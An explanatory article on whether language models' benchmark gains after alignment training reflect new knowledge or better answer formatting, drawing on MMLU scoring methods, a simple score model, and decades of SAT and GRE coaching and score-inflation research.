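# Capability gain or test-taking skill: what higher benchmark scores after alignment training show

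## What a multiple-choice score measures and what training can change

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions, each with a few listed answers, that researchers use to compare language models. They often run the same benchmark on a model twice, once after its initial training on text and again after the further training that turns it into an assistant. The second score is often higher and sometimes lower. A higher score may mean that the model knows more, but the score would also rise if the model had only learned to state its choice in the form the scoring program expects. Nobody can tell which happened from the two scores alone.

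### Base models and post-training

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A *base model* has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining doesn't mark questions as needing answers, so a base model given an exam question may continue with the answer or with more exam questions.

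*Post-training* is all the training after that stage. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward it for answers that people are predicted to prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, an AI company, did this. Crowdworkers talked with a model, saw two candidate replies at each step and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The team trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores as the reward. Post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless is called *alignment training*. A drop in benchmark performance after it is called an *alignment tax*, and a rise is called an *alignment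 bonus*. Bai and colleagues reported taxes in their small models and bonuses in their large ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without human judges, using problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code, as Lyu (2026) explains in *Same Answer, New Box*. This matters for interpreting test scores because the reward depends on the program finding the right answer in the model's text, so RLVR directly rewards putting answers where a program can find them. RLHF rewards whatever people like, which may or may not include a plainly stated answer.

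The distinction between base models and assistants has also become less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and that the StableLM 2 developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. A recent "base" model may therefore already have had a lot of training on exam questions, and a comparison that starts from it will leave out whatever that training added.

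### MMLU, and what examples in the prompt do

The standard example of such a benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many are practice questions for real exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. Untrained crowdworkers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each field would score about 90%.

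By 2024 developers reported an MMLU score for virtually every language model, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). The test has since become too easy for the strongest models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, replaced it on its public leaderboard because models had reached the human baseline and some had possibly trained on the questions, as the company explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Researchers still use MMLU heavily. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, uses MMLU results for 4,272 models.

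A model can be tested *zero-shot*, with only an instruction before the question, or *few-shot*, with solved examples placed first in the prompt. MMLU supplies five examples per subject. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, scored 43.9% with them and about 37.7% without them, using the same weights. Five solved questions on nutrition cannot contain the answers to the hundred or more that follow, so most of the six-point gain must come from the examples showing the model what kind of continuation the test requires. A similar gain after training may therefore also reflect a better grasp of the test format rather than new knowledge.

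### Three ways to score one question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, includes a grade-school science question about whether Earth's core is mostly made of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. Evaluators have three main ways to determine whether a model's answer is iron, and a model that knows the fact can be marked wrong under each.

The first method compares the probabilities of the option letters. The prompt lists the options as A to D and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator then checks the probability the model assigns to each of the four letters as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. This method ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example where the model's most probable next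 token is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The model still gets the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three. A method that has the model write its answer would mark it wrong.

Letter scoring also requires the model to connect each letter with the answer beside it, an ability that Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it favoured "A". When they reversed the order, so that "A" stood for French beans, it favoured "A" again. A model that does this throughout a test will score near chance however much it knows. Gu and colleagues saw the ability appear during pretraining when they tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open base model, on MMLU at successive stages. Its letter scores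 stayed at the level of random guessing until it had trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, although a different scoring method showed that it was already learning the subject matter during that period.

That other method is *cloze scoring*. The prompt contains the question but no options. The evaluator inserts each answer text in turn after "Answer:" ("basalt", then "iron", and so on) and computes how probable the model finds it. This suits a base model, since continuing a text is exactly what it has practised. The trouble is that a probability of words is not a probability of being right. Long answers come out less probable than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so evaluators usually correct the raw figure. One correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters in the answer. Another compares the answer's probability after the question with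 its probability after the bare word "Answer:", that is

ln [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:") ],

which removes the advantage of phrases that are common anywhere. Gu and colleagues apply it where the right answer may be an odd expression, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub".

No correction fully removes the problem. Robinson and colleagues describe a hypothetical question asking which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. The correct line may score below a plainer sentence because the line's English is unusual. The model also sees each option separately, so it cannot compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense alone. Strong models score much lower under cloze scoring than under letter scoring. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B, a base model from Meta, got 93.7% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge with letter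 scoring and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Both protocols remain common in late 2026, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026).

The third way is to let the model write a reply, often with its reasoning first, and then run an *answer extractor*, a program that finds the final answer in the text. Many extractors use regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "the word 'Answer', a colon, then one letter". Lyu shows how an extractor can mark a correct reply wrong. On a question about average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of it trained by RLVR ended with the letter B inside a LaTeX box, a typesetting command that frames a final result. Both were right, but an extractor that looks only in boxes marked the first wrong. Lyu calls the part of a score gain that arises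 this way the *format gain*, and has measured it on released models.

Other replies fail because they hit a length limit before reaching an answer, refuse, or reason towards one option and then print the letter of another. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based extractors often underestimate models for reasons like these, and that using a second language model to extract answers introduces its own systematic errors.

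### The same weights, different scores

The scoring method alone can change a model's MMLU score by about 15 percentage points. Hugging Face investigated why LLaMA-65B, an early Meta model, scored far lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. It ran three public MMLU programs on the same weights. One compared the probabilities of the answer letters and gave 63.6%. Another had the model generate a letter and gave 63.7%. The third compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, and gave 48.8%. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored higher with the third program, at 33.3%, than with the two letter-based programs, where it got about 26%, hardly better than guessing.

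Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because some evaluators choose the scoring method to suit the model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than a hundred languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and an answer extractor for instruction-tuned ones. This is a sensible way to measure each model fairly, but the difference between the two scores mixes the effect of training with the effect of changing the scoring method.

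Even when every model is tested with the same method, the measured gain from training can depend on which method is used. Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two models built from it by further training, InstructGPT on human preferences and Codex on computer code. The table shows accuracy in percent with five examples in the prompt; the cloze figure is the best of three versions.

| Benchmark | Scoring | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
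|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | cloze | 57.4 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| | letters | 41.4 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | cloze | 76.4 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| | letters | 70.8 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | cloze | 57.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| | letters | 50.2 | 89.6 | 89.2 |

On the science questions, InstructGPT beats GPT-3 by 36 points with letter scoring but by only one point with cloze scoring. Some of the 35-point difference may still reflect real improvement, because cloze scoring holds down the scores of strong models. Codex's gain is harder to attribute to better knowledge of science. Its letter score on science facts doubled, although Robinson and colleagues report that its extra training consisted entirely of Python files, which are an unlikely place to learn elementary science. They suggest that code teaches symbol binding, because programmers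 constantly use a short name or an index to stand for something else. If so, most of the jump in letter scores came from GPT-3's successors becoming able to use the letters at all.

The problem is now smaller for some current systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with several prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for such a short test. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI concludes that the prompt now usually has a small effect for reasoning models on simple benchmarks, but adds that this was not always so. However, a before-and-after comparison includes a base model, and missing answers are mainly a problem with base models.

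### A worked model of the score

A little arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Suppose an extractor can read a share *r* of a model's responses, and every response it cannot read counts as wrong. (Most extractors work like this for a good reason: one that could skip items might skip the hard ones.) Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, with *m* options each. Then

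accuracy = r × [k + (1 − k)/m].

Suppose a model knows 60% of the items on a four-option test and guesses on the rest. If the extractor could read every response, the model would score 70%, which is 60 points plus a quarter of the remaining 40. If the extractor could read only three quarters of the responses, the score would be 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5%. Training that only made every answer readable would therefore raise the score by 17.5 points without the model learning any new items.

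If *r* stays at 0.75, the same gain requires the bracket to reach 0.70/0.75, or about 0.933, which requires *k* to be about 0.91. So a rise from 52.5% to 70% fits a model that has learned nothing, and it fits equally well a model that has gone from knowing 60 items in a hundred to knowing 91. It also fits combinations in between, such as *r* = 0.875 with *k* = 0.73, because one score gives only one equation in two unknowns. Falls are ambiguous in the same way. If training makes a model refuse or hedge on a quarter of the questions, its score can drop from 70% to 52.5% although it has forgotten nothing.

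The formula makes three assumptions that don't hold on real tests. It treats knowledge as all or nothing, but a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. It also assumes that a model that knows the answer always gives the right one when its response is legible. Finally, it assumes that a model without the knowledge does no better than chance, which is doubtful because Cho, So and Lee note in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* that models often score well when they see only the answer choices.

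The size of the effect depends most on the assumption that unreadable responses fall evenly on known and unknown items. Long, rambling replies that hit the length limit are probably more common on questions the model cannot answer. If the unreadable quarter of responses came entirely from items the model does not know, the score before training would be 63.75%, and making every response readable would add only 6.25 points. If it came entirely from known items, the starting score would be 45% and the gain 25 points. An analyst who knows *r* but has not checked which responses were unreadable can only say that the format effect is between 6.25 and 25 points.

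Under letter scoring, every response yields some letter, so a failure of symbol binding produces a guess instead of a zero. With the same 60% of items known and binding that works three quarters of the time, the score is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 59%. Training can then raise the score by about 11 points by fixing binding alone.

### Constructs, and three routes to a higher score

Specialists in educational testing had terms for this problem long before language models existed. The *construct* is the knowledge or ability that a test is meant to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Score differences that come from something else, such as small print or unfamiliar instructions, are *construct-irrelevant variance*. In the worked example, *k* is the construct, and score differences that come from *r*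 are construct-irrelevant variance.

What MMLU measures is less settled than its name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it "to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining", and therefore tested models without training them on the task. By that definition, alignment training should leave the score roughly unchanged, because it happens after pretraining. But they also wrote that a high score requires problem-solving ability, which post-training could well improve. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that multiple choice does not fully capture knowledge, and recommend having models construct and explain their answers.

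In 1982, Samuel Messick of Educational Testing Service, an American maker of standardised tests, described three ways in which preparation can raise a person's score. It can improve the abilities that the test measures, as good teaching does, which leaves the score as valid as before. It can also remove an irrelevant difficulty, such as anxiety or unfamiliarity with the question format, that made an earlier score understate the student's abilities. The new score is then more valid. Finally, it can teach tricks that exploit flaws in the test, such as never choosing an answer with certain telltale features, which makes the higher score less valid.

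Real improvement raises *k*, removing irrelevant difficulty raises *r*, and tricks raise the guessing term in the formula. For example, a model that can answer 60% of the items from knowledge scores 76% instead of 70% if it can pick the right option 40% of the time from the look of the options alone.

In Messick's middle case, a model learns to state its answers legibly, so its new score measures what it knows better than its old one did. But the increase in score overstates how much knowledge the model gained, because the old score was too low. Someone choosing a model to use today can trust the new score and ignore the old one, while someone studying how alignment training affects a model's abilities has to account for the error in the old score.

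### Knowledge, access, reasoning and test-taking skill

"Real improvement" still covers quite different changes inside the model. The simplest is that the model learns a new fact, one its weights did not hold before training. Another is better access to stored knowledge, where the model already had the fact but produced it only under some wordings of the question, and now produces it under most. Researchers call getting a model to show an ability it already has *elicitation*, and the five examples in an MMLU prompt are a simple form of it.

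Training could also raise scores by improving a model's reasoning, without teaching it new facts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could correctly spell out PEMDAS, the American acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. They wrote that the model knew about the rule but not how to apply it. Training that fixed this would raise its mathematics scores.

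*Test-taking skill* is any skill that raises the score without improving the knowledge or ability the test is meant to measure. It includes both putting the answer letter where the scoring program can extract it and exploiting clues in the options, so the term doesn't imply cheating. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, isolates part of this skill with a test in which the model is given a random token and must pick the letter of the option that contains it. The test requires no factual knowledge.

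These explanations lead to different predictions. A newly learned fact should show up under any reasonable scoring method and in questions without answer options. Gains from improved access should mostly disappear if the base model gets a better prompt before the comparison. Gains in reasoning should be concentrated on problems with several steps, and gains in test-taking skill should appear or disappear as the question format changes. The predictions overlap most when training teaches a model to write out its working before it answers, because doing so can help it recall a stored fact, complete a calculation and give a clearly labelled answer letter in the same reply.

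## Coaching experiments with human test-takers

Researchers who try to separate ability from test-taking skill in people have mostly studied *coaching*, which means short preparation aimed at one test. They have studied the SAT most, which American colleges use in admissions. Its verbal and mathematics sections are each scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of about 110 points. In 1965 the College Board, which owns the SAT, said that coaching added fewer than ten points on average, but coaching companies later promised gains of hundreds of points.

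### Random assignment on the SAT

The most direct way to settle such a dispute is to assign coaching at random, because the coached and uncoached groups should then be alike in everything else. Evans and Pike of Educational Testing Service (ETS) did this in 1973, when almost nobody else had. They designed a seven-week course of Saturday morning classes and randomly assigned students to four groups. Three groups each worked on a different type of mathematics question, and the fourth learned only general test-taking skills. The researchers' best estimate was that the specific instruction added about 25 points in mathematics. Because the comparison group also had some preparation, this is the gain from working on a particular question type beyond any gain from general advice.

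Alderman and Powers (1980) studied secondary schools' existing programmes for the verbal section. Some schools had more applicants than places, so the researchers could assign places by lottery. Other schools agreed to delay the course for randomly chosen students, who served as the comparison group. The programmes raised verbal scores by 4 to 16 points.

Powers and Alderman (1983) tested a much cheaper form of preparation, a longer information booklet from the College Board with advice on test-taking, a review of mathematical concepts and a full practice test. Before the booklet was published, the researchers sent it to a random sample of registered students. Those students knew more about sensible test-taking, such as when to guess, and were less anxious and more confident than students who had not received it. Their mathematics scores were about 8 points higher, but the researchers found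 no significant effect on verbal scores.

An experiment like this measures the effect of offering preparation, which can differ considerably from the effect of using it. ACT, Inc., which runs a rival admissions test, gave a randomly chosen group of students free access to its online course and found no difference in their scores. But *Exam ready* (2025), a review by the American research institute Brookings, reports that more than half of those students never opened the course, and the rest spent an average of 2.1 hours on it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what the course would do for someone who worked through it.

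### Why the gains of coached students mislead

Coaching companies usually advertise how much their customers' scores rose, which includes what the customers would have gained without coaching. Briggs (2001) shows the size of that gain in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, using a national survey that followed American students through high school. He compared the SAT scores of about 3,500 of them with their earlier scores on the PSAT, a very similar preliminary test. The average student, coached or not, gained 33 points in mathematics and 27 in verbal.

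Students who took a commercial course gained 17 points more than the others in mathematics and 13 more in verbal. They made up 16% of the sample, so their own average gains work out at about 47 and 38 points. A company could truthfully advertise a combined rise of 85 points, although students without a commercial course gained about 55 points over the same period.

Even the remaining 30 points can't all be credited to coaching, because students chose whether to take a course, a problem known as *self-selection*. The coached students in Briggs's sample came from wealthier families, spent more hours studying outside school and cared more about the reputation of the colleges they were applying to. They were also more likely to have private tutors and parents who encouraged them to prepare. Students like these might improve faster than their classmates even without a course.

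Briggs used linear regression to estimate how far coached students outscored uncoached students who were similar on other measured characteristics. When he controlled only for the earlier score on the same section, coaching appeared to add 19 points in mathematics and 14 in verbal. Adding family background and school record reduced the estimates to 14 and 8. When he also included motivation and other forms of preparation, they were 15 and 6, a total of 21 points, or about a quarter of the 85 that a company could have advertised.

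Regression can adjust only for what a survey recorded, and this one did not record how motivated each student was. Briggs also used a Heckman model, a pair of equations meant to estimate the selection bias itself, and got nearly the same figures. That is reassuring, but it isn't equivalent to assigning students to coaching at random.

The US Federal Trade Commission had faced the same difficulty in the late 1970s, when it investigated the advertising of coaching companies. It obtained enrolment records from the companies and SAT scores from ETS, and estimated that the most effective school it studied added 20 to 30 points on each section. When ETS reanalysed the data, its researcher Don Rock had three scores for each student, one from the PSAT and two from the SAT before and after coaching, so he could see how fast students were improving before coaching. Those who later took a course were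 already improving faster than the others, which accounted for part of their later advantage in verbal scores. Across the reanalyses, only one of three schools had a significant effect, of roughly 12–18 points in verbal and 20–30 in mathematics.

Coaching companies kept up their claims after the SAT was redesigned in 1994, and the College Board paid for a new survey. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, had data on more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of whom had attended courses outside school. Using several methods to adjust for self-selection, they estimated that coaching added 6 to 12 points to verbal scores and 13 to 26 to mathematics scores. These are averages, and the gains differed between courses. Coaching raised mathematics scores by 5 to 17 points for one large company's customers and by 31 to 38 for another's, though the first company did somewhat better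 on the verbal section.

Hansen (2004) also analysed students who took the SAT in 1995–96, but used a different method, full matching, which groups coached students with similar uncoached ones. He estimated a similar combined gain, about 27 points, according to the blogger jefftk in *SAT Coaching*.

Official announcements still sometimes report score gains without a control group. In 2017 the College Board reported that students who spent 20 hours on its free online course, built with Khan Academy, had raised their combined scores by an average of 115 points. Brookings points out that this figure included the growth expected between the PSAT and the SAT. A 2020 follow-up compared users with non-users and found that students who practiced for at least six hours had an advantage of 21 points, or 39 for the few who also followed one of the recommended study practices.

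### Reviews, and doubts about the sponsors

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades education research, considered 26 eligible studies of SAT and ACT coaching and found that six met its standards. Based on those six, it rated coaching as having "positive effects" in *ACT/SAT Test Preparation and Coaching Programs* (2016). The rating doesn't measure how much coaching helps. Some of the evidence is also thin. The Clearinghouse's entry for *The impact of computer-assisted coaching* (2016) describes a randomised trial with only 40 students.

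*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 28 experiments and quasi-experiments from several countries, found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. For college admissions tests, the average gain was 0.14, which would be about 15 points on an SAT section, and was not statistically significant. For all other tests, many of them tests of English as a foreign language, the average gain was 0.41.

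Hao and colleagues also compared types of programme. Those that taught test-taking skills raised scores by 0.35 standard deviations, and those that did not raised them by 0.05. Broad teaching of a subject, without a focus on the test, had no measurable effect. Test-taking skill may not explain all of these differences, because the programmes' designers did not assign content at random, and a programme that teaches guessing strategies may also be better organised or teach more of the subject. Instruction aimed at the tested subject but not at the exact questions did as well as narrow drilling (0.33 against 0.32), which is hard to explain by test-taking tricks alone.

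Much of the SAT evidence comes from ETS or from studies the College Board paid for, and both organisations had reason to hope that coaching had little effect. Betsy Jane Becker's 1990 literature review found that published studies sponsored by ETS reported much smaller effects than others, even when their designs were comparable, according to FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT*. FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised testing, also publicises higher estimates. In *Redux*, it describes a researcher named Kaplan who calculated that his own mathematics course added 63 points beyond a control group's gain.

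We can't infer the effect of a typical course from one course taught by its own evaluator, though its result is a reason not to treat the average effect as the maximum. Briggs is more useful on the question of bias, because he had no connection with the testing or coaching companies and his estimates are close to those of Powers and Rock.

### The GRE's analytical section

ETS found that one of its own tests was far more coachable. In October 1977, it added an analytical ability section to the verbal and quantitative sections of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which applicants to American graduate schools take. Like the other two sections, the new one was scored from 200 to 800. More than half of its questions were of a new type called *analysis of explanations*. The candidate read a short story in which somebody acts to bring about an effect, followed by a later result. The candidate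 then sorted a series of statements into five categories: those that contradicted the story, might explain the result, could be deduced from the story, were relevant to an explanation, or were irrelevant to one. In a second type, *logical diagrams*, the candidate chose the arrangement of circles that showed how three nouns were related. The remaining questions, grouped as analytical reasoning, were logic puzzles on topics like seating plans, and short arguments to assess.

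ETS staff first saw signs of a problem in October 1978, when routine statistics showed that analytical questions were harder in the scored sections of the test than trials had predicted. ETS tried out future questions on real candidates in the fifth section, after the scored analytical questions in the third and fourth. One possible explanation was that candidates did better in the trial because they had just spent most of an hour on questions of the same kind.

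Two studies then tested deliberate preparation. Swinton and Powers (1983), in *A study of the effects of special preparation on GRE analytical scores*, gave a short course to 25 volunteers at a university and compared them with the 415 other candidates who took the test there on the same day. After adjustment for verbal and quantitative scores, the volunteers scored about 66 points higher on the analytical section. They had chosen to attend, so this figure has the same weakness as the surveys of SAT coaching.

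The second study removed that weakness. In *Effects of Self-Study of Test Familiarization Materials for the Analytical Section*, Powers and Swinton (1982) mailed practice tests, explanations of answers and suggested strategies to random samples of candidates four or five weeks before the test. They varied both the materials and how strongly they encouraged people to use them. The best-prepared group scored about 53 points above the control group after roughly four hours of study at home. In *A Summary of the Research Leading to the Revision of the Format*, Wild, Swinton and Wallmark (1982) attribute about 33 of those points to the full set of materials and 20 to the encouragement. In both studies, nearly all of the improvement came from two question types, analysis of explanations and logical diagrams, while analytical reasoning scores barely changed.

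### Practice within a single test

ETS also measured the effect without coaching anyone. In April 1979 it gave three editions of the GRE and moved whole sections between them, so that some candidates met a set of questions early in the test and others met it at the end, after practice on similar ones. *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types* (Swinton, Wild and Wallmark, 1983) reports the results for about 1,400 candidates in each group. On one set of 40 analysis-of-explanations questions, candidates averaged 18.3 right when the set came first and 21.7 when it came second. On the other set, the averages were 16.9 and 18.0. Averaging the two differences gives a practice effect of 2.2 questions. One set may be easier than the other, but comparing each set with itself cancels this out.

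Two more experiments in 1980 repeated the measurement and extended it to other question types. One type, *supporting conclusions*, was a possible replacement in which candidates picked the smallest set of sentences that supplied the information in a statement. The table gives the number of extra correct answers after practice.

| Question type | Questions in the set | Extra correct answers | Extra per question |
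|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of explanations | 38–40 | 2.2–2.6 | 0.06 |
| Logical diagrams | 15 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Supporting conclusions | 25 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Analytical reasoning (puzzles) | 11 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Logical reasoning (arguments) | 23 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

An extra 0.06 per question is six percentage points, which happens to be about what GPT-3 gained on MMLU from five solved examples.

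Swinton and colleagues attributed some of the effect to the directions. The five categories of analysis of explanations took time to understand, and candidates had to read the instructions within the 25 minutes allowed for the questions. Candidates who already knew the categories could start work at once and would make fewer errors in applying them, and this helped on all 40 questions because the categories never changed. Questions that ask which assumption an argument makes have no such categories to learn. In *Relationships of Test Item Characteristics to Test Preparation/Test Practice Effects*, Powers (1986) pooled ten studies that reported results by question type and also found that coaching and practice helped more on types with complex directions.

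Another hypothesis, from the 1950s, was that practice would raise scores on any question type with the same answer options throughout. It fitted three of the four such types on the GRE but failed for quantitative comparisons, where practice produced no visible gain. Swinton and colleagues also could not tell how much of the effect came from knowing the instructions and how much from practising the questions. Their verbal and quantitative results are less secure because they had to cut 50-minute sections in half, which left candidates with proportionally less time after reading the directions.

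In response, the GRE's governing board considered sending practice materials to everyone, changing the question types or dropping the analytical score. Wild and colleagues concluded that sending out materials would not even out the advantage, because people who received the same package in the self-study experiment had used it to different degrees. The board chose to change the questions. From October 1981 the analytical section consisted only of puzzles and arguments, which had made up 21% of the old section, and new analytical scores were no longer comparable with old ones.

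Powers and Swinton (1985), in *The Impact of Self-Study on GRE Test Performance*, then ran a similar experiment on the revised test and found no practically significant effect on any section. ETS had meanwhile begun screening proposed question types for within-test practice effects. A large effect was enough to disqualify a question type, because ETS reasoned that anything candidates could pick up in an hour would be at least as easy to coach.

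### What a coaching gain could mean

The size of a gain depends heavily on the test. ETS gave random samples of candidates printed material to study alone for the SAT and the old GRE analytical section. The SAT material raised mathematics scores by 8 points, while the GRE material raised analytical scores by 53, although the GRE group spent only about four hours preparing. The candidates and materials also differed, but the test itself is the most likely explanation, because preparation had almost no effect on the GRE section after its two unfamiliar question types were removed. A large gain from a few hours' work is therefore some evidence that the earlier scores reflected unfamiliarity with the questions.

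The later scores were not necessarily worse measures of ability. The GRE board dropped analysis of explanations even though performance on it correlated relatively well with undergraduate grades. Powers later went back to the self-study experiment, which had randomly assigned candidates to ten preparation conditions, to see whether preparation had weakened that relation. He found that analytical scores tracked grades in the last two years of college more closely in conditions where candidates had spent more time on the materials. Across the ten conditions, the correlation between time spent and the strength of this relation was 0.70. *Effects of Test Preparation on the Validity of GRE Analytical Scores* attributes this to preparation reducing irrelevant sources of difficulty, the second of Messick's three routes. Ten conditions are few, and the result concerns practice with unusual directions,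 so it doesn't show that coaching in general has this effect.

SAT results are harder to interpret because a typical course mixes several kinds of help. The College Board's booklet explained when to guess and also reviewed mathematical concepts, so the 8-point gain could reflect test-taking skill, mathematics or both. Evans and Pike taught students to handle particular question types, which may well have also taught them some algebra. Random assignment shows that the preparation caused the gain, but not which part was responsible. Swinton and colleagues did not think practice effects were damning in themselves, and remarked that a question type "totally immune to experience" would be a strange measure of an ability that people develop. To find out what coached students have learned, researchers need to measure the same ability with a second test that the coaching did not prepare them for.

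## Studies of whether human score gains carry over to other tests

Education researchers call a second test of this kind an *audit test*. Koretz (2015) explains in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that a test covers only a small sample of a subject, but people treat the score as a measure of the whole subject. If students have improved at the subject, their scores should also rise on a different sample of it. If scores rise only on the test that teachers prepared them for, at least part of the rise is probably *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger than the rise in ability.

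Most audits are of American schools, because states have increasingly judged schools and teachers by test results since the 1970s. The preparation in these studies is much broader than an SAT course, since teachers may change what they teach for a whole year. The students also don't choose whether to take part.

### What teachers do to raise scores

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies these responses by how they are likely to affect the meaning of a score gain.

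| What teachers do | What a higher score then means |
|---|---|
| Teach for longer, work harder or find better methods | Students probably know more |
| *Reallocation*: move time within a subject towards the topics the test emphasises | Students know those topics better, but the score overstates their grasp of the subject if the neglected topics matter |
| *Coaching*: practise question formats, scoring rules and other incidental features | Students may not know even the tested topics better |
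| Cheating | Nothing about what students know |

Reallocation can inflate a score even when every answer on the test reflects real knowledge. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, the test covers six of them, and students can answer half the questions on each topic. Their teacher then moves lesson time from the untested topics to the tested ones, and the students come to answer 70% of the questions on the six tested topics and 30% on the other four. The test score rises by 20 points, but an audit test on all ten topics would show a gain of only four points, from 50% to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. Real tests also leave out material. According to Koretz, New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered 58% of the state's standards over three years, while those in Massachusetts covered 90%.

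Coaching also makes the score misleading about the tested topics. New York repeatedly asked seventh-graders which of four numbers in scientific notation was the largest. Koretz points out that a student can learn to pick the largest exponent, and then the largest number in front of it, without knowing what an exponent is. An audit test with the same kind of question would not detect this, so a good audit has to vary the format as well as the content. Similarly, a language model that had only learned to state an option letter clearly would score higher on every benchmark that requires option letters.

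"Coaching" has a narrower meaning in Koretz's framework than in the SAT studies, since a typical SAT course also teaches some mathematics. Koretz, like Messick, accepts that practice with a very unusual format can make scores more accurate.

### The first audit

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban school district, which they agreed not to name. The district had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another after 1986. The district reported results as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 stands for the seventh month of third grade and was the national midpoint for the time of year when these students took the test.

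In 1986, the last year of the old test, the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics. The median fell to 3.7 when the new test was introduced, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990, a gain equivalent to six months' learning. That year the researchers also gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83, four months below the 1986 result. The gain on the new test did not carry over to the old one. The 1990 students may still have known as much mathematics as the 1986 students, whose classes had been geared to the old test.

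Because the old test might have covered different mathematics, the team also wrote a test that matched the content of the district's curriculum and new test but used other formats, including open-ended questions. These formats were harder, so the researchers first used students in two other districts to put both tests on a common scale. Students in the audited district then scored seven months lower on the team's test than on the district's new test.

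Another possible explanation is that students didn't try as hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave some students a parallel form of the district's test, with different questions of the same kinds. Scores were within one month of the official results, so low effort can hardly explain a seven-month gap.

The reading results were weaker. Students scored three months lower on the rewritten test, but the median student did as well on the old test as on the new one. The study also covered only one grade in one district. The researchers randomly divided schools among the audit tests, which makes comparisons between the tests fairer, but they did not randomly assign pressure to raise scores. The design can therefore show that scores failed to carry over, but not directly what teachers had done to cause this.

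### State tests against the national test

Later audits mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students across the country. Each student answers only some of the questions, and no school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

Kentucky offers a particularly good comparison because its legislature required the state test to reflect NAEP's content. The test, introduced in the early 1990s, carried rewards and sanctions for schools. Koretz reports that after two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. A 1998 study by Koretz and Sheila Barron found that, after three years, mathematics gains in fourth and eighth grade were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Kentucky's test consisted mainly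 of written answers and practical tasks, so score inflation is not limited to multiple-choice tests. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent inflation either, because teachers can still neglect other material that matters.

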